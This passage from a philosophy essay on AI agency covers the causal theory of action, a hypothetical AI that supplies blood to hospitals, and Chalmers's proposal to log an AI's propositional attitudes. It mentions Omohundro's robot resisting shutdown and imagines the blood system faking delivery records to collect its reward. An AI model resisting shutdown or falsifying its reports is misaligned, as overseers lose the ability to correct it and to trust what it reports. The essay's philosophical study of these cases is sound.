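Shanahan adds that a superhuman AI without a self might have no wish to reproduce or modify itself. The intelligence explosion would then stop, because the AI would lack what Chalmers's argument calls motivation. This seems doubtful. Omohundro's robot resists being switched off because it wants to play chess, and it need not value its own existence. An AI without a sense of self that wanted to cure malaria would likewise have a reason to make itself more capable. Shanahan says he is exploring a possibility rather than making a prediction, and he allows that superintelligence might arrive before any AI lost its sense of self.

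In *Letters from the Ocean Terminus*, Roden discusses Neil Cassidy, a human character in Bakker's novel *Neuropath*. Cassidy alters his own brain and reports that he is "no longer fooled into thinking that 'I' do anything at all". He also alters other people's brains, with horrible results. A detective trying to stop him would still need to know what he was planning.

### The agent who disappears

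Removing action altogether would mean denying any real difference between a burglar forcing a door and a storm flooding a cellar. Some philosophers think the causal theory of action comes close to this by accident. In *What Happens When Someone Acts?* (1992), David Velleman complains that on this theory a desire and a belief cause an intention, the intention causes a movement, and the person is only the place where these events occur.

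In Velleman's example, a man meets an old friend to settle a small disagreement. They end up shouting, and the friendship is over. He later realises that old grievances had made him resolve to end it, and that this resolution had caused his hurtful remarks. The case seems to meet every condition of the causal theory, but the man feels that the remarks came from his resentment rather than from him.

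Jennifer Hornsby argues more broadly in *Agency and Actions* (2004) that anyone who describes the world only as a series of events will find no agents in it, and that adding more events will not help. People can also do something intentionally when no event takes place. For example, a guest who wants the last piece of cake but leaves it for somebody else makes no movement that her intention could have caused.

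Causal theorists can reply that their account leaves nothing out. A person digests her lunch when her stomach and intestines do certain things, and nobody objects that this description omits her. Likewise, she acts when her beliefs and desires cause her movements in the right way. But the comparison doesn't explain why the man felt left out of his own quarrel, a feeling people don't have about digestion.

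Others hold that the person herself, rather than any event inside her, causes the action. The philosopher C. D. Broad objected that this cannot explain an action's timing. A woman who raises her hand at noon also existed at eleven, so her existence alone doesn't explain why she raised it at noon.

Velleman's solution is to add a motive, the desire to act in accordance with reasons. A person acts when this desire adds its weight to the strongest reasons. It played no part in the quarrel. A critic could ask why this desire, which is only one more mental state, should represent the person any better than resentment does. Velleman answers that people can step back from their resentment and ask whether to act on it, but cannot step back from the desire to act for reasons in this way, because asking the question already expresses that desire.

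This is the most promising answer because engineers could check whether an AI system has a similar process, one that reviews its other motives and can overrule them. A system without one might still pursue goals, but it would be more like the man in the quarrel than like someone who has thought about what to do. The complaint applies equally to people and machines, so it gives no special reason to deny that machines act.

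### An AI system described by its computations

Suppose an AI system keeps a city's hospitals supplied with blood. It runs on a language model with 100 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Such a model performs roughly two operations per parameter for each word it writes, so 1,000 words of instructions to drivers take about 200 trillion operations. Its engineers record every operation without mentioning a goal in the record.

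They would need a much longer description. The sentence "It gets blood to the hospitals that need it before the blood expires" is enough to predict most of the deliveries. As with Dennett's five bars, someone could add the details it leaves out, such as which van goes where, and still write down far less than 200 trillion operations.

The engineers would also find it harder to predict what the system would do when circumstances changed. Suppose the vans have crossed the same bridge every day for years, and the bridge closes. Someone who only extended the past pattern would expect a queue of vans at the barrier, while someone who knew the goal would expect the blood to go another way. The engineers could get the right answer by running the computation with the closure as input. But they would have to run it again for a flood or a strike, and they would have a list of results with no account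 of what those results had in common.

An observer can get the goal wrong. If training rewarded the system whenever it recorded a delivery, it might respond to the closure by recording deliveries that never took place. Its goal would then be better described as getting deliveries recorded. Goals can't explain other behaviour. If the system crashes whenever a hospital's name contains an apostrophe, the engineers need to look at the computations.

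An account without agency would lose the most in explaining why different mechanisms produce the same result. The Martians had the same difficulty with the stockbroker. Suppose the city later replaces the language model with a program that searches through possible routes, and four human dispatchers take over when the computers fail. Whichever is in charge when the bridge closes, the blood goes by river. We can explain all three cases by saying, "They were trying to get the blood there, and the river was the only way left."

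Churchland replies to arguments of this kind with an example from alchemy. Alchemists thought that a spirit called mercury made metals shine and melt. When chemists found no such spirit, an alchemist could have said that being "ensouled by mercury" only meant shining, melting and combining in certain ways, whatever the metal's atoms were like. This defence would have protected a bad theory from chemistry. Churchland thinks that functionalists, who define beliefs and desires by what they do rather than what they consist of, are protecting folk psychology in the same way.

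But the two groupings differ in what else they let us predict. Anyone who groups the dispatchers with the two programs can predict that each would go back to the road if the bridge reopened, and might try a helicopter if the river froze. The alchemists could predict much less from their grouping, and chemists had to sort the substances again. Churchland's reply still limits the conclusion. The example shows that we need some concept that covers all three, which need not be the everyday concept of desire.

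### Reading attitudes off a machine

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, thinks that people will need concepts of this sort to understand AI systems. He recommends working out a system's propositional attitudes from its internal mechanisms as well as its behaviour. Knowing which concepts are active is not enough, because a system in which "kill" and "humans" are both active might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Knowing the whole proposition is not enough either, because a system that believes a war has broken out is very different from one that has a war as its goal. His long-term aim is what he calls thought logging, a running record of a system's most relevant attitudes.

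He accepts that belief and desire may be too crude for this and that researchers may have to devise better categories. He would also allow "generalised" attitudes that do not require a mind. For instance, a thermostat may represent the temperature as 60 degrees and aim at 70. This answers much of Churchland's argument, because it keeps the role of beliefs and desires but leaves open what fills that role.

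The 2026 conference abstract *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* raises the problem of indeterminacy for this plan. It argues that if several sets of attitudes fit a system equally well, a thought log will depend partly on the interpreter's choices.

For example, suppose the blood system sends a van over a damaged bridge if the chance that the bridge will hold, multiplied by the value of the delivery, exceeds the trip's cost of 3. It sends the van. It may give the bridge a 0.8 chance of holding and value the delivery at 5, or give the bridge a 0.4 chance and value the delivery at 10. Both products are 4, so the decision fits both interpretations.

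Engineers could test the two interpretations by offering the system another delivery over the same bridge, one worth 6 under both. Under the first interpretation the product is 4.8 and the van goes, while under the second it is 2.4 and the van stays. A sceptic could revise the value of the new delivery as well, but the revision would have to fit everything else the system does. The engineers could also look inside the system for a number that falls when inspectors report new cracks in the bridge.

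Some of the remaining freedom may be harmless. Davidson compared it to the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit, which assign different numbers to the same temperature. If two logs implied the same behavior in every possible situation, safety would not require anyone to choose between them. The danger arises when two logs imply the same behavior in every situation so far but different behavior in one that nobody has tested. "Supply the hospitals" and "get deliveries recorded" might fit the system's behavior equally well until the bridge closes. In that case the engineers lack evidence, but there is still a fact for them to discover.

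The abstract concludes that we must either stop treating attitudes as whatever the best interpretation attributes, or find much stricter rules for interpretation. DeVita's *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* criticises the same approach for attributing too many mental states to AI systems. Both criticisms are reasons to look for mechanisms inside a system before trusting a log of its thoughts.

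### Whether usefulness is a reason to believe

It can be useful to talk as if something existed when it doesn't. Navigators find their position at sea by treating the stars as points on a huge sphere that turns around the Earth. The method works because the stars are very far away and the Earth rotates. Since this explanation doesn't require a sphere, nobody now believes in one.

The same question can be asked about goals, and the answer could be different for the blood system. Suppose the engineers find that it compares the likely results of each route, picks one that delivers the blood in time, and picks again when a route closes. This explains why talk of its goal predicts its behaviour, and the explanation describes something that pursues a goal. The usefulness of the talk is then good evidence that the system is an agent in the looser senses used by Dennett or by Kenton and colleagues.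 If the engineers instead found an enormous table with an entry for every situation, whoever compiled the table would have done the comparing and choosing. The engineers could still talk about the system's goal for convenience, as navigators talk about the sphere.

The case for richer kinds of agency is weaker. The same discovery would not show that the system had beliefs and desires in Davidson's sense, or a self that had them. Until somebody finds a mechanism that can't be explained without these concepts, predicting the system's behavior successfully with them justifies using the words but not believing everything they imply.

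A complete list of computations could leave goals out without implying that there are none. *Reduction, Elimination, and the Mental* (1991) compares reducing the mental with identifying water as H₂O, which did not show that there was no water. Similarly, someone who listed every computation in the blood system would not have to add its goal separately, because the goal would consist in how those computations worked together.

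Some systems have no agency to describe. Saying that the desert factories want to spread adds nothing to a description of their fixed program. It might also lead someone to expect them to build a bridge when they reached a river, when in fact the program would keep running until the machines fell in.
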